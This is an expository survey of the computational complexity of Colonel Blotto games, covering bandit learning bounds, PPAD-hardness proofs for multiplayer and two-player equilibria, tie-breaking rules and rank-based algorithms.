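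In 2021, Vincent Leon and Rasoul Etesami gave a bandit algorithm specifically for Blotto. Kontogiannis and colleagues list its running time as at best of order n⁷k⁵/ε³, or 10¹⁹ steps for an error of a tenth in this example. The running time could be far longer because it also depends on 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ when the player is exploring. λ measures how well exploration covers the least-tested combination of positions, and it can be exponentially small. The barycentric spanner removes the dependence on λ from the newer bound.

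Published running times for the same algorithm can differ because authors scale payoffs differently. Beaglehole and colleagues give the running time of their exact table as nk²L²/ε², where L is the maximum payoff. With k battlefields worth 1 each, L = k, and the time becomes the nk⁴/ε² in the comparison above. If the battlefields are worth 1 in total, L = 1, and the time is nk²/ε².

### Fewer rounds, but more work in each

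When each round is a real advertising campaign, the number of rounds matters more than the computing time. Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) give the best guarantee on the number of rounds, in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They study a player who repeatedly chooses a path through a network and learns only its total loss. Blotto is one of their applications because each allocation is a path through the layered graph.

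The algorithm keeps a flow through the graph and draws a path by choosing each edge with probability proportional to the flow on it. The next edge depends only on the current point, so given that point, the edges before it are independent of the edges after it. The algorithm can therefore estimate a path's loss without inverting a table of pairs.

Let B(u) be the average loss before reaching point u, among paths that pass through it, and A(u) the average loss afterwards. Among paths that use an edge from u to v with loss y, the average total loss is

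B(u) + y + A(v).

The average total loss among paths that pass through u is B(u) + A(u). For any path, if we add the averages for its edges and subtract those for the points between the edges, all the B and A terms cancel, leaving only the path's own losses. The player can estimate these averages from observed totals, again using implicit exploration to keep the estimates from becoming too large.

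For a graph with |E| edges and N paths, Maiti and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(|E| T log N), apart from logarithmic factors in |E|. The bound holds with high probability against opponents who react to the learner's play. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every graph of a given size. To cover arbitrary graphs, they add shortcuts that replace long stretches of a path with a few edges. These shortcuts are unnecessary in Blotto, because every path already has exactly k edges.

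On the layered graph, the simpler version of the bound is of order √(k|E|T), or about nk√T, when the battlefields are worth 1 in total. For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, an error of a tenth takes about 5 × 10⁷ rounds, compared with 10¹⁰ for the kernel method. An error of a hundredth takes about 5 × 10⁹, compared with 10¹³. (In the notation used here, the paper's summary table lists √(k³nT) for Blotto. That is even smaller when soldiers outnumber battlefields, but it would require a graph with only about nk² edges.)

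The drawback is that the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem over all possible flows in each round. This takes polynomial time, but Kontogiannis and colleagues consider the total running time impractical, partly because the method calls the ellipsoid algorithm. They leave open whether kernels could achieve regret of order √T with a reasonable dependence on the size of the game.

### Swap regret from totals alone

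In *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger goal of low swap regret. They combine bandit feedback with the 2023 method that runs several copies of a learner at different speeds.

The player follows one copy per round and sees only the total payoff, so the other copies must learn from an action they did not choose. The player uses the table Σ for the mixture of all the copies to form one estimate of the payoffs, and passes that estimate to every copy. The estimate is correct on average but may be very noisy for an action that one copy plays often and the others rarely play. To limit the noise, every copy explores a barycentric spanner some of the time.

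The paper does not list Blotto among its applications, but it does list paths, so the method applies to the layered graph. (*The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, by two of the same researchers, cites it as related work on learning in Blotto.) Its bound on total swap regret is

45 T log(d log T) / log T,

when the payoff per round is between 0 and 1. For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, d is 51,510, and the bound does not fall below T, the largest possible regret, until about 10³⁴² rounds. The paper contains no experiments that might show faster learning in practice.

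A lower bound shows that learning must be slow on some action sets, where no algorithm can guarantee swap regret below order T/log⁶ T as long as T is at most exponential in d^(1/14). This does not rule out faster learning in Blotto, because the bound is for specially constructed action sets. It also covers a very narrow range of T at ordinary sizes, since d^(1/14) is about 2.2 here.

Even with a much better rate, the result would not yet give players a way to reach a correlated equilibrium from observed totals, because it bounds expected swap regret against an opponent who fixes all payoffs in advance, whereas players who learn together react to one another. Kontogiannis and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound can hold with high probability for the swap regret in the actual run.

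## 2026: computing a Nash equilibrium among several players is hard

Learning algorithms find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of Blotto for any number of players, but they find a Nash equilibrium only when two players have strictly opposed interests. Nobody had found an efficient algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium in the general case, or proved that one was unlikely to exist.

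Two papers from autumn 2026 give such a proof for games with player-specific values, where a battlefield may be worth more to one player than to another. In September, Bichler and Ghosh showed that the problem is hard even if every player has only three soldiers. In October, Vasilis Pollatos and Andreas Kontogiannis showed in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* that it is hard even with only five players. Both papers use the ordinary rules, which split ties equally.

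### PPAD and hardness reductions

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the hard part is finding one. NP-completeness, the best-known theory of hard problems, fits this task badly because it is about yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind.

A typical PPAD problem involves a finite network of arrows in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The solver starts at a point that has an arrow out but none in, and the task is to find an end of a path. The path from the starting point must end somewhere, because the network is finite and the path can't run back into itself without giving some point two incoming arrows. But the network has exponentially many points, and the solver has only a short program that computes the neighbours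 of any given point. Following the path could take exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

Papers published in 2009 by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table is PPAD-complete. This means that the problem is in PPAD and that every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it.

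A hardness proof for Blotto uses the same kind of translation, called a reduction. One fast procedure turns any instance of a known PPAD-hard problem into a Blotto game, and another turns any equilibrium of that game into a solution of the original instance. A fast algorithm for Blotto would then solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Most researchers doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. The proof concerns the worst case, so many particular Blotto games may still be easy.

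### Two ways of being slightly wrong

An ε-Nash equilibrium limits only what a player could gain on average by switching strategies, so a player can still occasionally play a much worse allocation. For example, a player who uses an allocation 0.5 worse than the best one once in a hundred draws loses 0.005 on average.

An ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium rules this out because every allocation that a player uses with positive probability must earn within ε of the best response. Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is also an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, but some ε-Nash equilibria are not ε-well-supported.

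Bichler and Ghosh prove that finding a δ-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant δ, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then transfer the result to ordinary equilibria by cleaning up the blunders. Suppose p players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = δ²/(8p). Call an allocation bad if it earns more than δ/2 less than the best response. A player's bad allocations can have a total probability of at most

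ε / (δ/2) = δ/(4p),

since otherwise dropping them would gain more than ε. Now every player deletes the bad allocations and rescales the remaining probabilities. The changes by all p players together shift the payoff of any allocation by at most δ/4. An allocation that was within δ/2 of the best is therefore still within δ/2 + 2 · δ/4 = δ of it, and the result is well-supported.

An algorithm for (c/p)-Nash equilibria, with c = δ²/8, would therefore also find δ-well-supported ones, so finding (c/p)-Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard too. The constants in the proof make δ slightly less than 10⁻⁶ and c about 10⁻¹³.

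### A circuit made of battlefields

The reduction starts from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved PPAD-hard. An instance is a circuit whose wires may run in loops. Each variable takes a value between 0 and 1, and three kinds of gate restrict the values:

- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the input is strictly between 0 and 1, the output can be anything.
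- AND outputs 0 if either input is 0, and 1 if both are 1. Otherwise the output can be anything.
- PURIFY copies an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs. If the input is strictly between 0 and 1, at least one output must still be exactly 0 or 1.

The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. Three NOT gates in a ring have no solution in zeros and ones, but setting all three variables to 1/2 works. Setting every variable to 1/2 would always work if the circuit had only NOT and AND gates, but PURIFY gates rule this out.

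In the Blotto game, each variable v becomes a player with three soldiers who values two battlefields, V0 and V1, at 1 each. Every other player who values these battlefields has at most one soldier. Two soldiers are therefore enough to win one battlefield outright, and a third adds nothing there but earns a share of the other. In equilibrium the player uses only the allocations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The variable v counts as 0 if the player sends two soldiers to V0 at least 98 per cent of the time, and as 1 if the player sends two to V1 at least that often. Otherwise, v counts as a value in between.

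Additional players enforce the gates. For the gate v = NOT(u), the following group handles the case u = 0 using two extra battlefields, X and Y.

| Player | Soldiers | Battlefields it values |
|---|---|---|
| Player u | 3 | U0 at 1, U1 at 1 |
| Detector | 1 | U0 at 1, X at 1/20 |
| Blocker | 2 | X at 1, Y at 11/10 |
| Guard | 1 | Y at 1 |
| Two pressure players | 1 each | Y at 1, V1 at 3/10 |
| Player v | 3 | V0 at 1, V1 at 1 |

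Every player also has four private reserve battlefields, each worth only 1/1400 (1/10,000 for the guard). During the construction, no player receives the value of a battlefield that has no soldiers on it.

Suppose u is 0, so player u has two soldiers on U0 at least 98 per cent of the time. On U0, the detector could earn at most half the value in the remaining 2 per cent, which is at most 0.01 on average. On X it earns at least 0.025, even if it has to share, so it moves to X.

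The blocker now shares X with another player. While the guard is on Y, the blocker would earn at most 1/2 + 11/20 = 1.05 by splitting its soldiers between X and Y, but it earns 1.1 by sending both to Y. If the guard left Y, the blocker would want to split again, and the guard would then return. The guard's reserves are worth so little that it returns if the blocker splits even 0.07 per cent of the time. The blocker therefore has both soldiers on Y more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

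This makes Y almost worthless to the two pressure players, who earn more from their reserves. Suppose player v sent two soldiers to V1 less than 98 per cent of the time. V1 would then be worth visiting, so both pressure players would go there. Player v could earn at most 1 + 1/3 from (2, 1), because V1 would be split three ways. The allocation (1, 2) would win V1 outright and earn at least half of V0, for a total of at least 3/2. Player v would therefore always choose (1, 2), which contradicts the assumption. So player v sends two soldiers to V1 at least 98 per cent of the time, and v is 1.

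A mirror-image group watches U1 and can put pressure on V0. When u is 0, its detector earns enough by staying on U1, its blocker splits, and its pressure players stay where they are. When u is 1, the two groups swap roles and v becomes 0.

The AND gate uses the same groups with different numbers of pressure players. Each input has three pressure players for the value 0 and one for the value 1, so a 0 on one input outweighs a 1 on the other. The PURIFY gate relies on the detectors' thresholds. A detector certainly moves if player u has two soldiers on its battlefield more than about 95 per cent of the time, and certainly stays if this happens at most 55 per cent of the time. The probabilities for U0 and U1 add up to 1, so they can't both exceed 55 per cent, and at least one detector certainly stays. Each output depends on one detector, so at least one output is exactly 0 or 1.

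The construction would fail if players placed soldiers on battlefields they don't value. A counting argument shows that the reserves prevent this. A player who wastes a soldier could gain by moving it to a private reserve, unless opponents place more than three soldiers on those reserves on average. But the reserves are worthless to opponents, so those soldiers are wasted too. Each player who wastes soldiers would therefore need to have more than three wasted soldiers on their reserves on average, which is impossible because no player has more than three to waste.

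The proof needs a well-supported equilibrium here because in an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, each player could still waste a soldier with a probability of order ε. With p players, these stray soldiers could add up to about pε on a single battlefield and disrupt a gate, so the result for ordinary equilibria needs an error of c/p. Bichler and Ghosh also show that if the rules let players send soldiers only to battlefields they value, an ordinary equilibrium is hard to find even with a constant error.

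### Small action sets, hard game

A player with only three soldiers never has an exponentially large set of allocations. The ring of three NOT gates becomes a game with 33 players and 150 battlefields, in which such a player has 573,800 of them. A laptop can list them all and find a best response by checking each one. (The proof also covers games in which every player has exactly three soldiers. Players with fewer receive extra soldiers and private battlefields valuable enough to keep them busy.)

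This problem is hard because of how the players' incentives chain together, not because of the size of the action set, which made Blotto a benchmark. Each player reacts to a few others through ordinary wins, losses and ties, and a long enough chain of reactions can carry out any computation that Pure-Circuit can express. The dynamic program that finds best responses still works, and so do the algorithms for CCEs.

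The last step of the proof returns to the usual rule, under which everyone shares an empty battlefield. These shares could disturb the comparisons above unless they are very small, so the proof adds unrelated circuits until there are more than a million players. The extra players don't affect the theoretical result, but the hard games are far from anything people would model with Blotto.

### Five players

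The circuit construction needs more players for every variable, so Bichler and Ghosh left open whether the problem becomes easy when the number of players is fixed. Pollatos and Kontogiannis answered this a few weeks later. (They developed the first versions of their proofs with ChatGPT and then revised them substantially.)

The reduction starts from a two-player game in which each player has q actions. If the row player chooses a and the column player chooses b, they receive payoffs A(a, b) and B(a, b) respectively, both between 0 and 1. Finding an equilibrium of such a game to within error 1/q is PPAD-hard. The Blotto game has five players. Two main players represent the row and column players, and the other three constrain their choices.

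There is one battlefield for every pair (a, b), plus a balancing battlefield for each row and each column. To play row a, the first main player sends a prescribed number of soldiers to every battlefield in that row and to the row's balancing battlefield. The second main player does the same for column b. Row a and column b share only battlefield (a, b), where the two players send equal numbers and tie. Each loses part of the battlefield's value in the tie. The reduction sets the values so that this loss is smaller when A(a, b) or B(a, b) is higher. The rest of the loss depends on the row and the column separately, and the values of the balancing battlefields cancel it.

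This works only if the main players use complete rows and columns. They can divide their armies differently, so the proof has to make every other division unprofitable.

The first safeguard is arithmetic. The prescribed number for the pair (a, b) stores the quantities 1, a, a², b and b² in separate digits of a large base. The total for a set of battlefields therefore reveals how many there are, the sum of their row labels and the sum of the squares. Suppose there are three rows, labelled 0, 1 and 2. The complete row 1 has three battlefields, with labels adding up to 3 and squares adding up to 3. Taking one battlefield from each row also gives three battlefields and a sum of 3, but the squares add up to 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. In general, if q labels add up to qa and their squares to qa², then

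Σ(aⱼ − a)² = qa² − 2a · qa + qa² = 0,

so every label equals a. Only a complete row has the right total to use up the army.

Two players called stabilizers make sending fewer soldiers than prescribed a bad idea too. If the prescribed number on a battlefield is c, each stabilizer sends a nearly uniform random number from 0 to c − 1. A main player who sends j soldiers must beat both, which happens with probability about (j/c)². Sending the full number therefore always wins, but sending half wins only about a quarter of the time. With a single stabilizer, half the soldiers would win about half the time, and the main player would have no reason to complete the set.

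The stabilizers behave this way only if the main players rarely disturb them, which the fifth player, the inspector, ensures. Each main player has a participation battlefield and usually sends the whole army there. The inspector can send its whole army there too, in which case it ties with a main player who is there and wins against one who has left to play a row or column. If the main player is away with probability x, inspecting earns (1 + x)/2. The inspector's alternative earns (1 + h)/2 for a small fixed h, so in equilibrium x is very close to h. When the main players do play rows and columns, their distribution over them gives the equilibrium of the original game.

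### What each proof keeps small

| | Bichler and Ghosh | Pollatos and Kontogiannis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Grows with the circuit | 5 |
| Soldiers per player | 3 | Grows with the source game |
| Source problem | Pure-Circuit | Two-player payoff table |
| Hard error, well-supported equilibrium | A constant | Not treated separately |
| Hard error, ordinary equilibrium | c/p | One over a polynomial in the size of the game |

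Neither result implies the other. The first theorem's proof works only for games in which the number of players p grows, so it does not show that computing an equilibrium with constant error c/5 is hard for five players.

By the paper's formulas, a source game with two actions per player becomes a five-player Blotto game with about 4 × 10¹⁷ battlefields, in which each main player has about 9 × 10¹⁵ soldiers. Most of the battlefields exist only to give players somewhere to put spare soldiers. The size is still polynomial in the size of the source game, which is all the theorem needs. The large action sets do matter here, because the main players' allocations have to store all the actions of the source game.

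The main players use rows and columns so rarely that the original payoffs barely affect what anyone earns. An approximate equilibrium must therefore be extremely precise to reflect those payoffs. In the example with two actions, the permitted error is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

Both papers therefore rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Algorithms this fast exist for two players with opposed interests. The theorem on well-supported equilibria also rules out algorithms that are polynomial only when ε is fixed. But neither paper shows that it is hard to find an ordinary equilibrium with an error of 1 per cent in a game where players can send soldiers anywhere. The proofs might be extended to cover this case, or a fast algorithm might exist.

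### One soldier each

The problem is easy if every player has a single soldier and ties split equally. An allocation is a choice of one battlefield, and a player's payoff is that battlefield's value divided by the number of players who chose it. This version of Blotto is a congestion game. Igal Milchtaich proved in 1996 that such games have a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, even when players value the battlefields differently. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking later gave polynomial-time algorithms for a wider class of games.

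One simple method adds the players one at a time. The newcomer takes the best battlefield available, which may make someone already there want to leave. That player moves to their best battlefield, which may push out someone else, and so on. Let bⱼ be the number of players on battlefield j before the newcomer arrived. At every stage just one battlefield has an extra player, so each player who moves goes to a battlefield with a higher value of vᵢⱼ/(bⱼ + 1). Nobody can return to a battlefield they have left, and the chain ends after at most pk moves. (Shares of empty battlefields change the payoff for being alone slightly, but the argument still works.)

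For instance, in the Boolean Blotto game with six players and two battlefields worth 1 and 1/4, the players have to randomise only if they must all use the same strategy. Otherwise, five can choose the more valuable battlefield and earn 1/5 each, while the sixth chooses the other and earns 1/4.

The problem's complexity is open when each player has two soldiers. A player can then concentrate or split them, so the game is no longer a congestion game. The circuit construction doesn't apply either, because it needs three soldiers per player, one on each of a variable's two battlefields and a third that can go to either.

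### Changing the tie rule

Splitting a battlefield's value equally among tied players matters on both sides of this boundary. Pollatos and Kontogiannis consider a rule that instead pays the full value to every player who ties for the most soldiers. A pure equilibrium then always exists, and their algorithm finds one for any number of players, any battlefield values and any budgets, in time polynomial even in the number of digits of the budgets.

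It works by using the largest army's allocation to set how many soldiers the other players need on each battlefield. Suppose there are four battlefields, and the player with the largest army has 10 soldiers and plays (7, 1, 1, 1). Any other player can then receive the full value of the first battlefield by placing 7 soldiers there, or of any other battlefield by placing 1, since matching the largest army is enough. A player with 8 soldiers and values of 5, 3, 2 and 1 can match it on the first two battlefields for a total value of 8, or on the last three for a total value of 6, and so plays (7, 1, 0, 0). The player with the largest army already receives the full value of every battlefield and loses nothing when others match it, so no player has a reason to change their allocation.

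If the largest army has fewer soldiers than there are battlefields, each player sends one soldier to each of their favourite battlefields. Under equal splitting, the approach fails because every player who matches a price takes part of the price-setter's payoff.

A tie-breaking rule might favour an incumbent or a well-known brand, so that each player's share of a battlefield depends on who is tied. Bichler and Ghosh allow any such rule as long as a player's share never rises when more players join the tie. Finding an equilibrium is then PPAD-hard even if every player has one soldier and every battlefield is worth 1 to everyone. The result holds for ordinary equilibria with a constant error, which is stronger than anything they prove for equal splitting when players can send soldiers to any battlefield.

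This reduction also starts from Pure-Circuit, but uses only seven players and two battlefields per variable. Four players are dummies who stay on their own battlefields and ensure that everyone else ties, so the tie rule sets the payoffs directly. A player for a variable normally receives 11/50 of a battlefield. When the variable feeding a NOT gate takes a certain value, another player moves to one of the output variable's battlefields. This lowers the output player's share there by 1/25, which is enough to make that player choose the other battlefield.

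### No harder than a two-player table

Besides proving hardness, both papers show that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium under equal splitting belongs to PPAD, even if ε is exponentially small. This puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. Membership in PPAD isn't obvious, because a solution has to be short enough to write down and a player can have trillions of allocations.

The flows of Behnezhad and colleagues solve that problem, since they describe a mixed strategy with only about n²k numbers. Calculating payoffs from them takes some care when many opponents can tie. Suppose a player sends r soldiers to a battlefield, and let c(t) be the probability that, among the opponents considered so far, exactly t also sent r and the rest sent fewer. If the next opponent sends fewer than r with probability L and exactly r with probability E, the new value is

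L · c(t) + E · c(t − 1).

Once every opponent has been included, the player's expected share is the sum of c(t)/(t + 1) over t. This takes about p² steps instead of summing over all 2^(p−1) sets of tied opponents.

For fixed opponents, a player's payoff is linear in the player's own flow, so Blotto is a concave game. A 2023 theorem by Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis shows that computing approximate equilibria of such games is in PPAD. Pollatos and Kontogiannis extend the argument to any payoffs that are additive across battlefields and whose expected values can be computed quickly. Some unequal tie rules don't meet this second condition. Bichler and Ghosh construct one that is easy to apply to any particular tie, but computing its average over all possible ties would solve a hard counting problem.

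Both papers compute approximate equilibria because exact ones may involve irrational numbers. The conditions that make a player indifferent between allocations are linear in the opponent's probabilities when there are two players, but with three they contain products of two opponents' probabilities, and solving them can produce square roots. In one example, three players with 3, 1 and 1 soldiers fight over three battlefields, which they value at (4, 7, 6), (3, 0, 6) and (0, 7, 4) respectively. In one equilibrium, the first player chooses (0, 1, 2) with probability (√8689 − 73)/70, or about 0.289, and (0, 2, 1) otherwise. The game also has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and it is not known whether every Blotto game with rational values has one.

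Finding an approximate equilibrium of multiplayer Blotto is in PPAD, and every problem in PPAD reduces to finding an equilibrium of a two-player payoff table. In principle, a Blotto game with Nᵖ joint outcomes can therefore be replaced by a two-player table of polynomial size, whose equilibria can be converted into approximate equilibria of the original game.

### Which cases remain open

The hard games in both papers combine several players with player-specific values, and Bichler and Ghosh ask whether either feature alone makes a game hard. The more natural question is about several players who agree on each battlefield's value. Under equal splitting, this is the game with whole soldiers that Boix-Adserà and colleagues left open. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the general case or proved that it is hard. The approximation scheme that Bichler and Ghosh published in November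 2026 also assumes common values, but it is for two players.

For two players with different values, Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove hardness only under payoffs more general than winner-takes-all, and they list the ordinary winner-takes-all rule as an open problem. The cases of three and four players are also open, since the reduction uses all five of its players and neither paper gives an algorithm for fewer.

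## 2026: two players whose interests are not strictly opposed

Two players don't always have strictly opposed interests. For example, two firms may both lose money in a city where they both open shops, and two political parties may care about different districts. Bichler and Ghosh note that the polynomial-time linear programs for Blotto rely on the game being constant-sum. The learning algorithm of Beaglehole and colleagues still works when the game is not constant-sum, but it then finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

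*The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, which contains the five-player result, also covers two-player games. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove that finding a Nash equilibrium in these games is hard even with quite simple battlefield payoffs, and they give an algorithm for games that are close to constant-sum.

### A payoff with a threshold

Under a single-threshold payoff, a player needs at least c soldiers on a battlefield to gain a foothold there. A player without a foothold earns nothing on that battlefield, while a player with one earns a if the opponent also has a foothold and a + z if not.

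Suppose there are two battlefields, A and B, and each player has 3 soldiers. Both thresholds are 2, so every allocation gains a foothold on exactly one battlefield. A foothold at A is worth 1 if both players have one there and 3 if only one does, while a foothold at B is worth 0 if shared and 2 if not.

| | Player 2 at A | Player 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at A | 1 and 1 (total 2) | 3 and 2 (total 5) |
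| Player 1 at B | 2 and 3 (total 5) | 0 and 0 (total 0) |

The players' total payoff depends on what they do, so the game is not constant-sum. The usual linear program finds the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. Here that strategy is to choose A or B with equal probability, which guarantees 1.5. But if both players do this, either could earn 2 by always choosing A, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. The program computes the best strategy against an opponent who wants to minimise the player's payoff, but the opponent in this game wants to maximise their own.

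The game has three equilibria. In two of them, the players choose different battlefields, and one earns 3 while the other earns 2. In the third, each player chooses A with probability 3/4 and earns 1.5. The game has no single value because a player's payoff differs between equilibria.

### Two battlefields and four levels

If battlefield payoffs can be arbitrary, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, as Kontogiannis and colleagues pointed out in 2025. This is easy to see with two players, because a player with n soldiers and two battlefields has n + 1 allocations, which can stand for the n + 1 actions of any game given as a payoff table. The payoffs on the first battlefield can then be set to the entries in the table. But with such payoffs, a player might do worse on a battlefield by sending one more soldier there, which makes little sense in a contest.

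Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore asked about monotone, piecewise-constant payoffs. In the version that Pollatos and Kontogiannis study, a player's payoff on a battlefield never falls when the player sends more soldiers, and never rises when the opponent does. For any fixed number of opposing soldiers, the payoff takes only a few levels. In ordinary Blotto, where tied players split a battlefield's value equally, the three levels are zero, half the value and the full value.

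They proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even with four levels and two battlefields, when the permitted error is one over a polynomial in the size of the game. The proof starts from games whose payoff tables contain only 0s and 1s, with at most three 1s in any row or column. Batziou, Fearnley, Ghosh and Savani had shown in 2026 that these games are hard.

The entries in a payoff table can go up and down from one action to the next, but battlefield payoffs must be monotone. Suppose that against one of the opponent's actions, player 1's six actions earn 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. This sequence is the sum of one that never falls and one that never rises. The first goes up by 1 wherever a run of 1s begins, and the second goes down by 1 just after a run ends.

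| Allocation | Payoff in the table | Part paid on battlefield 1 | Part paid on battlefield 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, player 1 sends more soldiers to the first battlefield and earns more there, while sending fewer to the second and earning less there. Three 1s can form at most three runs, so each part changes at most three times and has at most four levels.

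The payoffs must also never rise when the opponent sends more soldiers. Each part changes by at most 3 when the opponent switches to another action, so the construction deducts 3 points on each battlefield for every opposing soldier there. The opponent's army has a fixed size, so the deductions add up to the same total and don't affect anyone's choice. Adding a constant on each battlefield makes all the payoffs non-negative. Player 2's payoffs work the same way, and the equilibria of the Blotto game are exactly those of the original table.

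A game with 100 actions per player becomes a Blotto game with 99 soldiers each, so each player has only 100 allocations. As in the circuit construction with three soldiers per player, the difficulty doesn't come from the number of allocations.

The theorem also does not cover rough approximations. In this example, every outcome pays a player either 300 or 301 before scaling. Dividing by 301 brings payoffs to at most 1, and no player can then gain more than 1/301 by switching strategies, so every pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.004.

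### One threshold in each player's allocation

The four-level limit applies separately to each number of opposing soldiers, so the payoff can still change with every soldier the opponent adds. Pollatos and Kontogiannis remove this complication by using more battlefields. Their second theorem shows the problem remains PPAD-hard when every payoff has the single-threshold form of the first example.

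As in the five-player construction, the proof represents actions as rows and columns of battlefields, each with a balancing battlefield. The prescribed number of soldiers for each battlefield is now its threshold. For a game with two actions per player, the paper's formulas give eight battlefields and 1,529 soldiers for each player.

| Action | Soldiers on the shared battlefields | Soldiers on the balancing battlefield |
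|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2 to (0,0), 362 to (0,1) | 1,165 |
| Row 1 | 42 to (1,0), 402 to (1,1) | 1,085 |
| Column 0 | 2 to (0,0), 42 to (1,0) | 1,485 |
| Column 1 | 362 to (0,1), 402 to (1,1) | 765 |

The five-player proof needed three extra players to restrict the main players to complete rows and columns, but here the payoffs do this directly. Reaching a threshold of c soldiers gives a payoff of H · c whatever the opponent does, where H is large enough to outweigh everything else in the game. Player 1, who plays rows and earns nothing on the columns' balancing battlefields, therefore wants every soldier to count towards a threshold.

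The shared thresholds are all even and the army is odd, so player 1 has to reach the threshold on a balancing battlefield. Each balancing threshold takes more than half the army, so player 1 can reach only one. Reaching the one for row 0 leaves 364 soldiers, and the only shared thresholds that add up to 364 are 2 and 362. Player 1 has about 4 × 10¹⁸ allocations, and two of them are better than all the others, whatever player 2 does.

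The one battlefield that a row and a column share again encodes the original payoff. On battlefield (a, b), player 1 earns an extra 1 − A(a, b) for being the only player to reach the threshold, where A(a, b) is player 1's payoff in the original game. When the players choose row a and column b, both reach the threshold, so player 1 does not earn this extra amount. Extra rewards on the balancing battlefields cancel the other differences between rows, as before.

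### The rank of the combined payoff

The algorithm for easier games starts from the players' combined payoff, C(x, y) = u₁(x, y) + u₂(x, y), where x and y are their allocations. In *Games of fixed rank*, Kannan and Theobald proposed classifying two-player games by the rank of C, which is the smallest number of products f(x) · g(y) that add up to C. A zero-sum game has rank 0.

The totals in the game with battlefields A and B form the table

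| | Player 2 at A | Player 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at A | 2 | 5 |
| Player 1 at B | 5 | 0 |

Its rank is 2, because neither row is a multiple of the other. But this overstates how far the game is from constant-sum. Let a₁ be 1 if player 1 is at A and 0 otherwise, and define a₂ in the same way for player 2. Then

C = 5a₁ + 5a₂ − 8a₁a₂.

The terms 5a₁ and 5a₂ each depend on one player alone. As with the costs in Blotto with costs, we can therefore subtract 5a₁ from player 2's payoff and 5a₂ from player 1's without changing the equilibria. The combined payoff is then the single product −8a₁a₂, which has rank 1.

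Budgets can lower the rank further. Suppose there are two battlefields and each player has 10 soldiers. If the players send s₁ and t₁ soldiers to the first battlefield, their combined payoff there is s₁t₁. On the second it is −s₂t₂. Viewed separately, the battlefields contribute one product each. But s₂ = 10 − s₁ and t₂ = 10 − t₁, so the total is

s₁t₁ − (10 − s₁)(10 − t₁) = 10s₁ + 10t₁ − 100.

No product is left, and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The rank that Pollatos and Kontogiannis use takes both reductions into account. It is the smallest r for which

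C(x, y) = R₁(x) + R₂(y) + A₁(x)B₁(y) + … + A_r(x)B_r(y)

holds for all allocations that satisfy the budgets, where each function is a sum over battlefields.

Constant-sum Blotto has rank 0, because a constant needs no products. Blotto with costs also has rank 0. In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial characterised the two-player games that are equivalent to zero-sum games. For a table with m rows and n columns, *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) mentions a method that finds the equivalent game in about m³n³ steps. With a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, the method would take about 6 × 10⁷⁵ steps.

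Pollatos and Kontogiannis avoid the full table by working with marginals. They consider only changes in a player's marginals that lead from one real strategy to another. For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, there are 999 independent directions of change. Once the one-player terms are removed, a table with 999 rows and columns therefore has the same rank as the full table with 4.26 trillion. Ordinary Gaussian elimination then finds the rank and the functions in the formula.

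### Finding an equilibrium when the rank is fixed

The next step resembles the program for polymatrix Blotto. Let w₁ and w₂ be at least as large as the players' best-response payoffs. Then

gap = w₁ + w₂ − C

is at least the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, and reaches zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In a constant-sum game C is a constant, so minimising the gap is a linear program. Otherwise C contains products of the two players' probabilities, and the program is no longer linear.

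In the game with A and B, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the players choose A. The problem is to minimise

w₁ + w₂ − 5q₁ − 5q₂ + 8q₁q₂,

subject to w₁ ≥ 3 − 2q₂, w₁ ≥ 2q₂, w₂ ≥ 3 − 2q₁ and w₂ ≥ 2q₁. The only obstacle is the product q₁q₂. If q₁ were known, everything else would be linear, so one could try several values of q₁ and solve a linear program for each. For q₁ = 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, the smallest gaps are 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The three zeros are the three equilibria.

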